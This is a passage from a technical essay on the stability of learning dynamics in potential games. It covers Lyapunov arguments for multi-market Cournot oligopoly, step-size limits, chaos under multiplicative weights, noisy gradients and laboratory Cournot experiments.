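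The interior formula gives a different result because it assumes that the firms' projected velocities sum to the projection of their combined gradient. Without the boundary, firm 1 would reduce its supply to market 1 at a rate of 19, more than offsetting firm 2's increase of 6. Total supply would change at rates (−13, 10, 3), and Φ would rise at a rate of 139. But firm 1 has no supply in market 1 to withdraw, so total supply there increases, even though neither firm supplies that market at equilibrium.

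This cannot happen with only two markets and quadratic costs. All firms then compare the same two prices, and a firm that supplies more to a market has a stronger incentive to move supply out of it. So if a firm supplying nothing to market 1 still has an incentive to move supply out of it, every firm that does supply market 1 is reducing its supply there. Total supply therefore moves in the direction that raises Φ, even though some firms cannot move.

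### Linear prices

The three-market game has an exact potential because its prices are linear. Let the price in market k be aₖ − bₖsₖ, and suppose there are no costs. The formula for Φ becomes

Φ = Σₖ [aₖsₖ − ½(1 + 1/n)bₖsₖ²].

The exact potential P that we found earlier for such firms contains the sum of their squared supplies. That sum has a part that depends on the total and a part that depends on the dispersion:

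Σᵢxᵢₖ² = sₖ²/n + Σᵢ(xᵢₖ − sₖ/n)².

Substituting this into P gives

P = Φ − ½ Σₖ bₖ Σᵢ(xᵢₖ − sₖ/n)².

The exact potential P is therefore Φ minus half the dispersion, with each market weighted by the slope of its price. P and Φ have the same maximum value because there is no dispersion at equilibrium. The gap between P and its maximum is therefore the corresponding gap for Φ plus half the weighted dispersion. This sum is nearly Zhang and Ghanem's V, but V gives every market a weight of 1, whereas the correct weights in the example are 5, 200 and 5.

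At the profile in the table, the weighted dispersion falls at a rate of 1834.75 and Φ falls at a rate of 46.25, so P rises at a rate of 1834.75 − 46.25 = 1788.5. This equals the squared speed of play, 2(22.5²) + 6² + 22² + 16², as the general theory requires. P is strictly concave, so the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

The fixed weight of 1 is arbitrary because Φ is measured in money and R in squared quantities. Dividing all prices by 10, as a change of currency would, would also divide velocities by 10. At the same profile, the gap in Φ would rise at a rate of 0.4625 and R would fall at 1.985, so V would fall instead of rising.

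Caldentey and Haugh (2024), in *Multi-Market Cournot Equilibria with Heterogeneous Resource-Constrained Firms*, characterise the unique equilibrium for firms with unequal budgets that face linear prices. This equilibrium is also globally stable under gradient adjustment, by the exact-potential argument, if each firm's constraint depends only on its own sales and defines a closed, bounded and convex feasible set.

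### A repair for curved prices

For curved prices, we can keep Zhang and Ghanem's function and put a larger weight on the dispersion. Suppose that revenue functions have continuous second derivatives, which makes the payoff gradients smooth enough for paths to be unique. Let B be the steepest slope, in absolute value, of any price curve over the feasible range of supply. The new function is

V_B = [Φ(s*) − Φ(s)] + (B/4)R.

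We start with no costs. Firm i's payoff gradient differs from φ by pₖ′eᵢₖ in market k. Let

Q = Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ′|eᵢₖ²,

which is the dispersion weighted by the current price slopes.

Total supply changes at the rate Σᵢẋᵢ, so dΦ/dt = Σᵢ φ·ẋᵢ. Projection gives vᵢ·ẋᵢ = |ẋᵢ|², even at the boundary. Therefore

dΦ/dt = Σᵢ|ẋᵢ|² − Σᵢ(vᵢ − φ)·ẋᵢ.

An inner product of two vectors is at most half the sum of their squared lengths. The last sum is therefore at most ½Σᵢ|ẋᵢ|² + ½Σᵢ|vᵢ − φ|². Since |pₖ′| ≤ B, the sum of |vᵢ − φ|² is at most BQ. This gives

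dΦ/dt ≥ ½Σᵢ|ẋᵢ|² − ½BQ.

Φ can therefore fall only when the firms differ, and Q limits how fast.

Next we need to know how quickly the dispersion falls. Let nᵢ = vᵢ − ẋᵢ be the part of firm i's gradient that projection removes. Then

dR/dt = 2Σᵢeᵢ·ẋᵢ = 2Σᵢeᵢ·(vᵢ − φ) + 2Σᵢnᵢ·(s/n − xᵢ).

We can subtract φ because the deviations sum to zero over the firms. The first sum on the right equals −2Q. The second cannot be positive, because nᵢ is a normal vector and the average strategy s/n is feasible for every firm. Therefore dR/dt ≤ −2Q.

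Combining the two bounds, we get

dV_B/dt ≤ −½Σᵢ|ẋᵢ|² + ½BQ − (B/4)·2Q = −½Σᵢ|ẋᵢ|².

V_B therefore falls whenever any firm is moving. The equilibrium is the only rest point, so the speed has a positive lower bound outside any neighbourhood of it, as in the earlier proof for potential games with a single rest point. V_B is also zero only at the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

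In the three-market game, B = 400, so the dispersion has a weight of 100. At the profile in the table, V_B falls at a rate of 1985 − 46.25 = 1938.75. The proof guarantees a rate of at least half the squared speed, 894.25.

Costs need not be quadratic either. If c is convex with continuous second derivatives, the difference between firm i's marginal costs and those at the average strategy is a positive semidefinite matrix times eᵢ. The same inequalities hold if we include this matrix in Q and add the greatest curvature of c to B.

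Zhang and Ghanem do not appear to have published a correction of their own. In May 2026, the entry for *Multi-market Oligopoly of Equal Capacity* in RePEc, an index of economics papers, listed neither a journal version nor a correction. The later version of their taxi paper relies on the oligopoly paper for the theory.

### When the distance to equilibrium also falls

The repaired proof uses equal capacities and equal speeds of adjustment. If capacities differed, the average strategy might not be feasible for every firm. If speeds differed, φ would not cancel when we calculate dR/dt. Monotone games need neither assumption, and many games in Zhang and Ghanem's class are monotone.

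One sufficient condition is that the curvature of each revenue function, |Uₖ″|, never grows with supply, so that marginal revenue falls no faster as supply increases.

The first step is to show that the price curve is then convex. The price is total revenue divided by supply, so it is the average of Uₖ′ over all supplies from 0 to sₖ. Differentiating that average gives

pₖ′(s) = ∫₀¹ t·Uₖ″(ts) dt.

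Because Uₖ″ is zero or negative, it never falls if |Uₖ″| never grows. The integral then never falls as s rises, so pₖ″ ≥ 0.

Now let zᵢ be a small change in firm i's supply to market k, and let Z be the sum of these changes. In the derivative test for monotonicity, market k contributes

pₖ′(Z² + Σᵢzᵢ²) + pₖ″Z Σᵢxᵢₖzᵢ.

The sum Σᵢxᵢₖzᵢ is at most sₖ times the largest change |zᵢ|. So the absolute value of Z Σᵢxᵢₖzᵢ is at most ½sₖ(Z² + Σᵢzᵢ²). Since pₖ″ ≥ 0, the contribution is at most

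½(2pₖ′ + sₖpₖ″)(Z² + Σᵢzᵢ²) = ½Uₖ″(Z² + Σᵢzᵢ²) ≤ 0.

The equality holds because Uₖ = sₖpₖ. Summing over the markets shows that the game is monotone. It is strictly monotone if Uₖ″ is negative in all markets but one, since a firm with fixed capacity cannot change its supply to one market alone. Convex costs strengthen the result.

Linear prices satisfy the condition because Uₖ″ is constant. Revenue that levels off, such as 1 − e^{−s}, whose curvature is e^{−s}, also satisfies it. In these games the squared distance to equilibrium is a Lyapunov function, whatever the firms' capacities. The weighting used for Rosen's theorem also covers firms that adjust at different constant speeds.

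The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the price curve is concave, the same bound shows that market k's contribution is never positive when sₖ|pₖ″| ≤ 2|pₖ′|. A price of 6 − s² satisfies this inequality, although the curvature of its revenue, 6s, grows with supply. More generally, a price of a − bsʳ does so for any r from 1 to 3.

Monotonicity can fail when the price function curves more sharply. Suppose two firms divide their capacity between market 1, where the price is 1000 − s₁⁹, and market 2, where it is always 999. Let x and y be their supplies to market 1, so that s₁ = x + y. Firm 1's marginal revenue in market 1 exceeds that in market 2 by 1 − s₁⁹ − 9s₁⁸x, and firm 2's by 1 − s₁⁹ − 9s₁⁸y.

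If we move from (x, y) = (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.025), firm 1's figure falls by about 1.180 and firm 2's by about 0.397. The product in the definition of monotonicity is therefore

(−0.01)(−1.180) + (0.025)(−0.397) ≈ 0.0019.

A positive value is impossible in a monotone game, so this game does not satisfy Rosen's condition, diagonal strict concavity, with equal weights. It does not satisfy the condition with unequal weights either, because the firms are interchangeable. If the condition held for one pair of weights, it would also hold with the weights swapped, and adding the two inequalities would show that it holds with equal weights. The game is therefore not diagonally strictly concave for any weights, but the repaired Lyapunov function still proves that its equilibrium is globally stable when both firms adjust equally fast.

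For firms that adjust at different speeds, Zhang and Ghanem claim only local stability. This claim is easy to check if every firm supplies every market at equilibrium and Uₖ″ is negative in all markets but one. The cross-derivatives of two firms' payoffs in market k differ by (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)pₖ″, which is zero at equilibrium because both firms supply the same amount. The matrix of derivatives is therefore symmetric there. In each market, it has the eigenvalue pₖ′ for changes that leave total supply the same, and (n − 1)pₖ′ + Uₖ″ for equal changes by all firms. These eigenvalues are never positive, and because capacities are fixed, no change can be confined to the one market where they might be zero. Positive adjustment speeds cannot reverse the sign, so paths that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it.

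## Finite steps, noisy gradients and computing time

Players who adjust in finite steps can overshoot. Under continuous gradient adjustment, a player's velocity always matches the current slope of its payoff. In a finite step, the player uses the slope at its starting point throughout, even though the slope changes as it moves. Suppose a single player has payoff −x²/2 and moves by ρ times its slope, so that x becomes (1 − ρ)x. Play converges to zero if the step size ρ is below 2. If ρ = 2, the player jumps between x and −x forever, and if ρ is larger, each jump takes it farther from zero.

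With several players, each player's payoff slope also changes as the others move. The potential may then fall even when each player's step is short enough to raise that player's payoff if the others stayed still.

### Players who move in turn

The discrete version of gradient adjustment is gradient projection. Player i adds ρᵢvᵢ(x) to its strategy and moves to the closest feasible point. Ermoliev and Flåm studied this rule for players who move one at a time and see the others' latest choices.

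Let Kᵢ be a constant such that if player i moves a distance r while the others stay put, its own payoff gradient changes by at most Kᵢr. The theorem requires each player to move at least once in every block of some fixed length, with step sizes that stay a fixed margin above zero and below 2/Kᵢ. In a game with an exact potential, every limit point of play is then a rest point of gradient adjustment. If the potential P is jointly concave and has only one maximiser, play converges to it.

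The proof rests on two inequalities. Let d be player i's move. The new strategy is the feasible point closest to xᵢ + ρᵢvᵢ, so the part of the step that projection removes, ρᵢvᵢ − d, makes no acute angle with the direction back to the old strategy, −d. This gives

vᵢ·d ≥ |d|²/ρᵢ.

If the slope stayed constant, the player would gain vᵢ·d. A fraction s of the way along the step, the gradient has changed by at most Kᵢs|d|, which reduces the total gain by at most Kᵢ|d|²/2. P rises by as much as the player's payoff, so

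rise in P ≥ vᵢ·d − (Kᵢ/2)|d|² ≥ (1/ρᵢ − Kᵢ/2)|d|².

The right side is positive whenever ρᵢ < 2/Kᵢ and the player moves. Since P cannot rise above its maximum, the squared lengths of all the moves have a finite sum, so the moves shrink to zero. At a limit point, a step would therefore leave every player's strategy unchanged.

In the two-firm game, Kᵢ = 2, because selling one more unit in a market lowers a firm's own marginal revenue there by 2. The limit on the step size is therefore 1. A step of size ρ takes firm 1's share from x to x + ρ(5 − 4x − 2y)/2, or to the nearer endpoint if this is outside the feasible range. Away from the endpoints, it multiplies the firm's distance from its best reply by 1 − 2ρ. A step of size 1/2 lands on the best reply, and a step of size 1 lands equally far beyond it, where revenue is the same as before.

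The limit of 1 is exact for this game. At ρ = 1, deviations of (0.1, 0) from equilibrium become (−0.1, 0.1) after both firms have moved, then (0, −0.1), then (0.1, 0) again.

When players choose mixed strategies in a finite game, a player's gradient does not depend on that player's own mixture. We can therefore make Kᵢ as small as we like, so updating one player at a time raises the potential whatever the step size.

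Players may not know Kᵢ. Ermoliev and Flåm also prove convergence, under additional conditions, for players who shorten a proposed step until their payoff rises by at least a set fraction of what the slope predicts. A third method uses steps ρ₁, ρ₂, … that shrink over time, with

Σρₜ = ∞ and Σρₜ² < ∞.

The loss from overshooting is proportional to the square of each step, so the second condition keeps the total loss finite. The first condition keeps play from stopping too early. For example, with payoff −x²/2 and steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the player gets only halfway to zero, because the product of the factors 1 − 1/k² from k = 2 onwards is 1/2.

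### When both firms move at once

If the two firms start at x = y = 1 with a step of 0.8, they converge to 5/6 when they move in turn, but alternate between 1 and 0.6 forever when they move at the same time.

| Round | In turn: x | In turn: y | In turn: P | At once: x = y | At once: P |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.920 | 4.083 | 0.6 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 4.148 | 1 | 4 |
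| 3 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 4.158 | 0.6 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 0.783 | 0.856 | 4.163 | 1 | 4 |

If only one firm moved from 1 to 0.6, P would rise from 4 to 4.08. When both move, P falls to 3.84, because each corrects for the glut in market 1 as if the other were not doing so. From 0.6, the formula would take both to 1.16, but each has only one unit to sell, so they stop at 1.

Let a and b be the firms' deviations from equilibrium. When the firms move simultaneously and neither is at an endpoint, each round multiplies a + b by 1 − 3ρ and a − b by 1 − ρ. Both shrink only if ρ < 2/3. At ρ = 0.8, a + b changes sign and grows by 40% each round until the firms reach an endpoint, so almost every start leads to the same alternation.

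The proof for moves in turn also gives a step limit of the same form for simultaneous moves if we treat the whole profile as one player's strategy. Let K be the maximum rate at which the list of all payoff gradients changes with the profile. Simultaneous moves with a common step below 2/K then raise P. Here K = 3.

### More firms, and Theocharis's result

The step-size limit for simultaneous moves shrinks as the number of players grows. Suppose n firms choose quantities for one market, the price is a − bQ at total supply Q, and each firm has a constant unit cost. Then Kᵢ = 2b for each firm, but K = (n + 1)b. If the firms move in turn, their quantities converge for any step size below 1/b, whatever n is, but if they move simultaneously, the step size must be below 2/((n + 1)b).

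A best reply in this market is a gradient step of 1/(2b), which is below the simultaneous limit only if n < 3. Each round of simultaneous best replies multiplies the deviation of total supply by −(n − 1)/2. With two firms the deviation halves and the equilibrium is stable, with three it keeps its size and play oscillates, and with four or more it grows and the equilibrium is unstable. Theocharis published this stability result in 1960, as Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) recount. Palander had made much the same argument in the 1930s.

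The instability comes from the size and timing of the moves. The game has a strictly concave potential for every n, so continuous gradient adjustment converges, and so do best replies when players move one at a time.

Berglann and Flåm (2002), in *Stochastic Approximation, Momentum, and Nash Play*, use a market with ten firms, a price of 10 − Q and a unit cost of 1. At equilibrium, each firm supplies 9/11 (about 0.82). If they all start at 1 and then best-reply simultaneously, each cuts its supply to zero, because the other nine already supply enough to push the price down to cost. Each then raises its supply to 4.5, the best reply to an empty market, and all return to zero. Simultaneous gradient adjustment would converge with a step size below 2/11.

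In games without a potential, play may fail to converge even when players take turns making full best replies. One example is the Tullock contest, which generalises the lottery contest by allowing non-linear effort costs. In *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) report that best replies in turn converge if all players have the same cost function but can fail to converge if costs differ. They prove that continuous best-response dynamics converge in both cases, using as a Lyapunov function the total amount that players could gain by switching to their best replies. They also prove convergence when players move only a small part of the way towards their best replies at each step.

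### Chaos in congestion games

Large steps can also produce chaos in a game with a potential. The best-known examples use multiplicative weights, the discrete counterpart of the replicator dynamic. Under this learning rule, a player in each round multiplies the probability of each option by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that option's cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The learning rate ε lies between 0 and 1.

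Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, studied two players who each choose one of two resources. The cost of a resource is half the number of players using it. With a learning rate of ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, one extra unit of cost cuts an option's weight by a factor of about 22,000. From almost every start in which both players use the same mixture, the play settles into a cycle, with the probability of choosing the first resource alternating between about 0.145 and 0.855. When the second resource costs 1.4 times as much as the first, the dynamics are chaotic at a different large learning rate, meaning that an uncountable set of starting points exists from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again.

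A small change to the rule prevents this. If players instead multiply each probability by 1 − ε × cost, the expected potential improves in every round until the probabilities stop changing. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove this for all congestion games, with simultaneous moves and any learning rates that keep the multipliers positive. In the game with equal resources and equal starting mixtures, the new rule multiplies the odds of choosing the first resource by almost exactly (1 − x)/x when ε is close to 1. This brings both players very close to the equilibrium probability of 1/2 in one round.

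Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, applied the exponential rule to a large population of drivers on two routes. If a share x of N drivers takes the first route, the costs are (1 − b)Nx and bN(1 − x). The equilibrium share is b, which is also the unique optimum of a strictly convex potential that the drivers' choices tend to reduce. (Reversing its sign gives a strictly concave potential in the sense used so far.) Continuous adjustment from any interior start would therefore reach b. In steps, the share becomes

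x/(x + (1 − x)e^{a(x − b)}), where a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium is unstable when a > 2/(b(1 − b)). For an even split (b = 1/2), this threshold is 8. Above it, almost every path approaches a cycle of two points. As a grows, nearly all the drivers switch back and forth together, and their average cost approaches twice the minimum. For every other value of b, the paper proves that chaos appears once a is large enough.

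The average share over time still converges to b. The log odds, log(x/(1 − x)), change by −a(x − b) in each round, so they would be unbounded if the deviations x − b averaged anything other than zero. This is impossible because every path eventually stays within an interval that excludes 0 and 1. The fluctuations still raise congestion costs, however, because these costs increase with the square of the deviation.

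Projected gradient steps cannot produce chaos in this two-route game. Each step changes x by ρN(b − x)/2. When ρN > 2, the new share never increases with the old one, so the share after two steps never decreases with the starting share. The shares after every second step therefore form a monotone sequence and converge, so the worst outcome is a cycle of two points.

A lower learning rate can restore stability for a given population, but the required rate depends on the population's size, N. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) notes that if costs grow polynomially, as Nᵖ, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/Nᵖ. Unequal learning rates do not always help. According to the literature review in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), complex behaviour persists when players learn at different rates or adapt their rates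 over time.

### Noisy gradients

Players often know their slope only with error. In Berglann and Flåm's model, a new random event affects payoffs at each stage, and each player takes a projected step along the slope it observes. The events are independent draws, and the observed slope is correct on average. The step sizes shrink according to the two conditions given earlier.

A single player with payoff −x²/2 shows why the steps must shrink. If the observed slope is −x plus noise of variance σ², a constant step ρ < 2 leaves x fluctuating around zero with a long-run variance of ρσ²/(2 − ρ). Smaller steps reduce this variance but slow the approach to zero. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, x after k steps is the average of the first k noise terms, so its variance is σ²/k.

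Berglann and Flåm consider convergence well founded when the payoff gradients are monotone. For other games, they propose adding momentum, so that each player's velocity changes gradually towards its payoff gradient, like that of a heavy ball rolling with friction. They prove that play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the equilibria are isolated, the limiting differential equation has unique paths and a kind of accumulated energy stays bounded above. An exact potential on a closed and bounded feasible set guarantees the energy condition, because the accumulated energy equals the rise in the potential, but it does not guarantee the other two conditions.

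They simulated the ten-firm market with momentum and constant steps, multiplying the price by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. They set the sizes of the firms' responses using a tuning method for industrial controllers. Halving these responses slowed the approach to equilibrium when there was no noise, but reduced the fluctuations when there was.

In finite games, players may observe only the cost of the action they took. Bournez and Cohen (2018), in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, analyse a process in which every player draws an action from their mixed strategy, and then one randomly chosen player shifts a small fraction of probability towards the action they just played. The shift is larger when the cost was lower. As the maximum shift β tends to zero, the random path approaches a path of the replicator dynamic, with time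 rescaled so that one unit contains 1/β updates.

This theorem compares paths over fixed periods. It does not by itself determine where play ends up for a given β, and the replicator dynamic has rest points that are not Nash equilibria. Bournez and Cohen point out that an earlier convergence theorem for a similar process did not account for such points.

For potential games, they also show that the expected potential never falls, except because of any small perturbations added to the rule. Only one player updates at a time, and the expected potential is linear in that player's mixture, so random errors that average zero cancel out. When payoffs are curved, the same errors lower the expected potential in proportion to the square of the step.

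### Step limits without a potential, and computed market games

The distance to equilibrium also gives a step limit. Suppose the game is strongly monotone with constant μ, and its list of payoff gradients changes by at most L times any change in the profile. Projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them. Comparing a step from x with a step from the equilibrium x*, which does not move, we find that simultaneous gradient projection multiplies the squared distance by at most

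1 − 2ρμ + ρ²L².

This is less than 1 when ρ < 2μ/L². Bichler and colleagues state the same bound on ρ under a strong form of variational stability, which compares profiles only with x*. Their proof drops a term that is zero at interior equilibria but can be positive on the boundary, a problem that strong monotonicity removes.

For the two firms, μ = 1 and L = 3, so this limit is 2/9, a third of the true limit. But in the game with payoffs −x²/2 − 2xy and −y²/2 + 2xy, whose paths spiral into the origin, the limit of 2/5 is exact, because each round multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 − 2ρ + 5ρ². Rotation makes finite steps riskier, because each step follows a tangent to the curve and so ends farther from the origin than the continuous path would.

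In matching pennies, no fixed step size is small enough to stop paths from moving away from the equilibrium. Continuous paths circle the equilibrium, but each step of size ρ multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + 4ρ². Bichler and colleagues computed this game with steps of 0.05 and found that paths spiral outwards. At that step size, a path that starts 0.1 from the equilibrium takes about 320 steps to reach a distance of 0.5.

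Their survey also applies these tools to small models of markets and coordination. In one Tullock contest, two players compete for a prize worth 1, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its spending. At the equilibrium, each spends 1/2. Distance to equilibrium fails as a Lyapunov function for some starting points, but Bichler and colleagues find that it works within a radius of 1/3. They describe the payoffs as own-concave, but a player's payoff is convex in its own spending when it spends less than about 58% of what its opponent does. Spending 1/2 each is still an equilibrium, because no other positive amount earns a player more when its opponent spends 1/2.

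In a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes, both players prefer to choose the same event, but one earns 3 at the opera and 2 at football, while the other earns 2 and 3. With steps of 0.05, Bichler and colleagues use a distance argument to certify a region from which play reaches the opera equilibrium. This region covers about 31% of all starting mixtures, but half of all starting mixtures lead to that equilibrium, because play ends there whenever the players' starting probabilities of choosing the opera sum to more than 1.

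In a third example, rounding changes the equilibria. Two firms choose quantities between 0 and 1, and the price is 1 minus half of total supply. With continuous quantities, the only equilibrium is for each firm to choose 2/3. If firms must choose multiples of 1/7 but can randomize over them, there are three pure equilibria: (4/7, 5/7), (5/7, 4/7) and (5/7, 5/7). None is strict, so Bichler and colleagues conclude that their earlier guarantees no longer apply, and they suggest looking for Lyapunov functions for sets of equilibria.

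The game's exact potential serves as a Lyapunov function. At every equilibrium of the rounded game, one firm supplies 5/7 and the other mixes 4/7 and 5/7 in some proportion. All of these equilibria maximize the potential. Each firm's payoff is concave in its own mixed strategy, so gradient adjustment has no other rest points, and every continuous path converges to one of these equilibria. Expected total supply then lies between 9/7 and 10/7, close to the 4/3 of the continuous game.

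### How many steps convergence takes

With a jointly concave potential, simultaneous steps of 1/K have a guaranteed rate. Let x⁺ be the profile after one step from x, and let L now stand for the gap between P and its maximum. Combining the tangent-plane bound with the projection inequality gives

L(x⁺) ≤ (K/2)(|x − x*|² − |x⁺ − x*|²).

If we add these inequalities over T steps, the intermediate distances cancel. Since the gap never rises, it is at most K|x₀ − x*|²/(2T) after T steps from x₀. This is the continuous-time bound with t = T/K. If P is also strongly concave with constant μ, each step multiplies the squared distance to x* by at most 1 − μ/K, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes a roughly constant number of steps. In a market with many firms, K grows in proportion to the number of firms, and so does the number of simultaneous steps these bounds require.

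Without joint concavity, own-concave payoffs still allow a slower guarantee for finding an approximate equilibrium. Each step of 1/K raises P by at least K/2 times its squared length. P can rise by at most its total range R, so some step among the first T must be short. After that step, no player can gain more than

2D√(2KR/T)

by deviating, where D is the greatest distance between two profiles. To make this gain ten times smaller, the bound requires a hundred times as many steps.

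There is evidence that no algorithm, whether or not it uses gradient steps, is fast in general. In 2021 John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani proved that finding a nearly stationary point of a smooth function on a square is as hard as any problem that belongs to both PPAD and PLS. PPAD contains problems whose solutions exist for reasons related to fixed-point theorems, including finding a Nash equilibrium. PLS contains problems whose solutions exist because local improvements must eventually end. An algorithm that found nearly stationary points in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy could therefore be used to solve every problem that belongs to both classes efficiently.

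Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved the corresponding result for mixed equilibria of congestion games. Bournez and Cohen note that finding a pure equilibrium in such games is PLS-complete. These worst-case results do not apply to jointly concave potentials, for which convex optimisation provides efficient algorithms under standard conditions.

### Games whose state changes

Recent work on convergence rates extends gradient play to Markov games, in which players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the next state. A player's strategy is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In a Markov potential game, the players' long-run payoffs have an exact potential, which is a function of all their policies.

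Long-run payoffs are generally not concave in a player's policy. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) replaces concavity with gradient domination, which means that a player's gain from any deviation is at most a constant multiple of the gain predicted by the slope of its payoff in the best feasible direction. Every stationary point is then a Nash equilibrium. The convergence proof also uses the smoothness of the potential, which forces the steps to become short. With exact gradients, the calculation for own-concave payoffs carries over. After T steps, the largest possible gain from deviating at the best profile so far is at most a constant multiple of 1/√T.

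Learning is slower when players see only the payoffs they receive. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) reviews a method that estimates gradients from such data and has Nash regret of order T^{4/5}. Nash regret is the sum, over T rounds, of the most that any player could have gained by deviating in each round. Under this bound, the average regret per round falls as T^{−1/5}, so making it ten times smaller takes up to 100,000 times as many rounds. The paper itself proves high-probability bounds for games that only approximately have a potential.

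The same review cites a proof that natural policy gradient, which resembles multiplicative weights but handles many states, converges to a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games with constant learning rates. Those rates cannot be arbitrarily large, because a congestion game is a Markov potential game with one state, and there natural policy gradient uses the same exponential form of update that led to cycling in Palaiopanos and colleagues' two-player example.

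## Experiments with people in games that have a potential

If an equilibrium is globally stable, every player's strategy should converge to it. Laboratory studies often report averages, which can look stable while the players are still changing their strategies. For example, if four firms each supply 19.8 units at equilibrium, a market where they supply 5, 15, 25 and 34.2 has the equilibrium total, although no firm is at its equilibrium quantity.

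### Four-firm markets

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested a market of this kind with 48 people in 12 groups of four. Each group stayed together for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total supply, and each unit cost 1 to produce. For quantities qᵢ with total Q, the exact potential is

P = 99Q − ½(Q² + Σᵢqᵢ²),

which is strictly concave. The only equilibrium is for each firm to supply 19.8, making a total of 79.2, and it is globally stable under gradient adjustment. Simultaneous best replies would instead end up swinging the total between 0 and 198.

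The players knew the demand and cost conditions, and after each round they saw the price and their rivals' total supply. They had a calculator that found the most profitable reply to any rival total they typed in, and on average they used it in two rounds out of three. In half of the groups (treatment A), everyone could revise their quantity in every round. In the other half (treatment B), each player had a one-in-three chance each round of being made to repeat their last quantity, which is enough to make best replies converge.

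The two treatments had similar results, whereas they should have differed greatly if people played best replies. Total supply over the last 20 rounds averaged 84.0 in treatment A and 82.6 in treatment B, both slightly above equilibrium. The most common individual quantities were also close to 19.8.

Play became steadier but did not settle. Within a group, the standard deviation of total supply fell from 13.6 in the first half of the experiment to 8.2 in the second half in treatment A, and from 16.4 to 10.0 in treatment B. Total supply was still varying in the second half, so at least some players were still changing their quantities.

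One possible reason is that small mistakes cost almost nothing. A firm that misses its best reply by d units loses d² Taler, the experiment's currency. It earns about 392 Taler at equilibrium, so missing by 2 units costs 1% of its profit, or less than one German pfennig.

### Gradient steps, best replies and imitation

If firm i's rivals supply Sᵢ in total, its best reply is rᵢ = (99 − Sᵢ)/2. As in the two-firm example, a gradient step of size ρ moves the firm a fraction 2ρ of the way to that reply, so no experiment with these payoffs can distinguish gradient adjustment from partial best reply at a fixed rate. An experimenter could tell the two apart by doubling everyone's payoffs in a second treatment, which would double the speed of gradient adjustment but leave best replies unchanged.

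In treatment A, players moved all the way to their best reply only 5% of the time. In about half of cases they stayed put or went less than four fifths of the way, and in 21.5% they moved away from it. Fictitious play, in which players reply to the average of all past rounds, predicted their moves less well, and half of the moves went in the opposite direction from its prediction.

Huck and colleagues then estimated how far players moved towards several targets at once. In treatment A, the weights were 0.43 on the best reply, 0.32 on the average quantity of the other firms and 0.04 on fictitious play. They concluded that a mixture of best reply and imitation described the data best.

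Both parts of this mixture raise the potential. A weight of 0.43 on the best reply corresponds to a gradient step of about 0.21, well below the limit of 0.4 for four firms moving simultaneously. If everyone moves towards the average of the others, the quantities become more equal while total supply stays the same. This reduces the sum of squares in P, so P rises.

However, the same weights could come from players who weren't responding to anyone. Suppose each player draws a new quantity at random around 19.8 in every round. The expected change is then 19.8 − qᵢ, which happens to equal

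0.4(rᵢ − qᵢ) + 0.6(Sᵢ/3 − qᵢ),

because the terms in Sᵢ cancel. The regression would report weights of 0.4 on best reply and 0.6 on imitation, although the players did neither. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, found a related problem when they simulated players who followed known rules. A best-reply term tended to come out as statistically significant whichever rule the simulated players used.

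The actual weights differ enough from 0.4 and 0.6 to suggest that players responded weakly to rivals. Together, the weights imply that a player cut supply by about 0.11 units for each extra unit that rivals had supplied, compared with 0.5 for a full best reply. Total supply also moved much as it would under random draws. On average, such draws would carry none of a deviation in total supply over to the next round in treatment A and a third of it in treatment B, and the measured autocorrelations were −0.04 and 0.39.

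The stability of treatment A is the clearest evidence against best replies. An earlier duopoly experiment by Cox and Walker seems to support them. According to Huck and colleagues, play in that experiment converged to an equilibrium that was stable under best replies and almost never came near one that was unstable. They say further experiments are needed to explain why their own results differ.

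Gradient adjustment is consistent with both findings. Suppose there are two firms, each firm's payoff is concave in its own output, and each produces less when the other produces more. An equilibrium is then stable under simultaneous best replies exactly when it is stable under gradient adjustment, because both require the product of the two best-reply slopes to be less than 1. With four firms and linear demand, simultaneous best replies are unstable only because firms move too far at each step. People who move in small steps should therefore avoid Cox and Walker's unstable equilibrium and still settle near the equilibrium of the four-firm market.

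### What players know about the market

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, varied what players knew in the same market. The study had 120 participants, with six groups of four in each of five treatments. All the treatments included the one-in-three chance of having to repeat a quantity. The first row of the table is treatment B again, so it isn't independent evidence. The equilibrium total quantity is 79.2, and profits fall to zero at 99.

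| What players knew | Average total, last 20 rounds | Standard deviation over time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Demand and costs; rivals' total supply | 82.6 | 10.0 |
| Demand and costs; each rival's supply and profit | 91.6 | 9.6 |
| Only their own profit | 93.6 | 23.2 |
| Some facts about the market; each rival's supply and profit | 96.4 | 14.9 |
| Nothing about the market; each rival's supply and profit | 138.9 | 40.9 |

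The fourth row leaves out one group, in which a player chose almost the maximum quantity in nearly all of the last 20 rounds.

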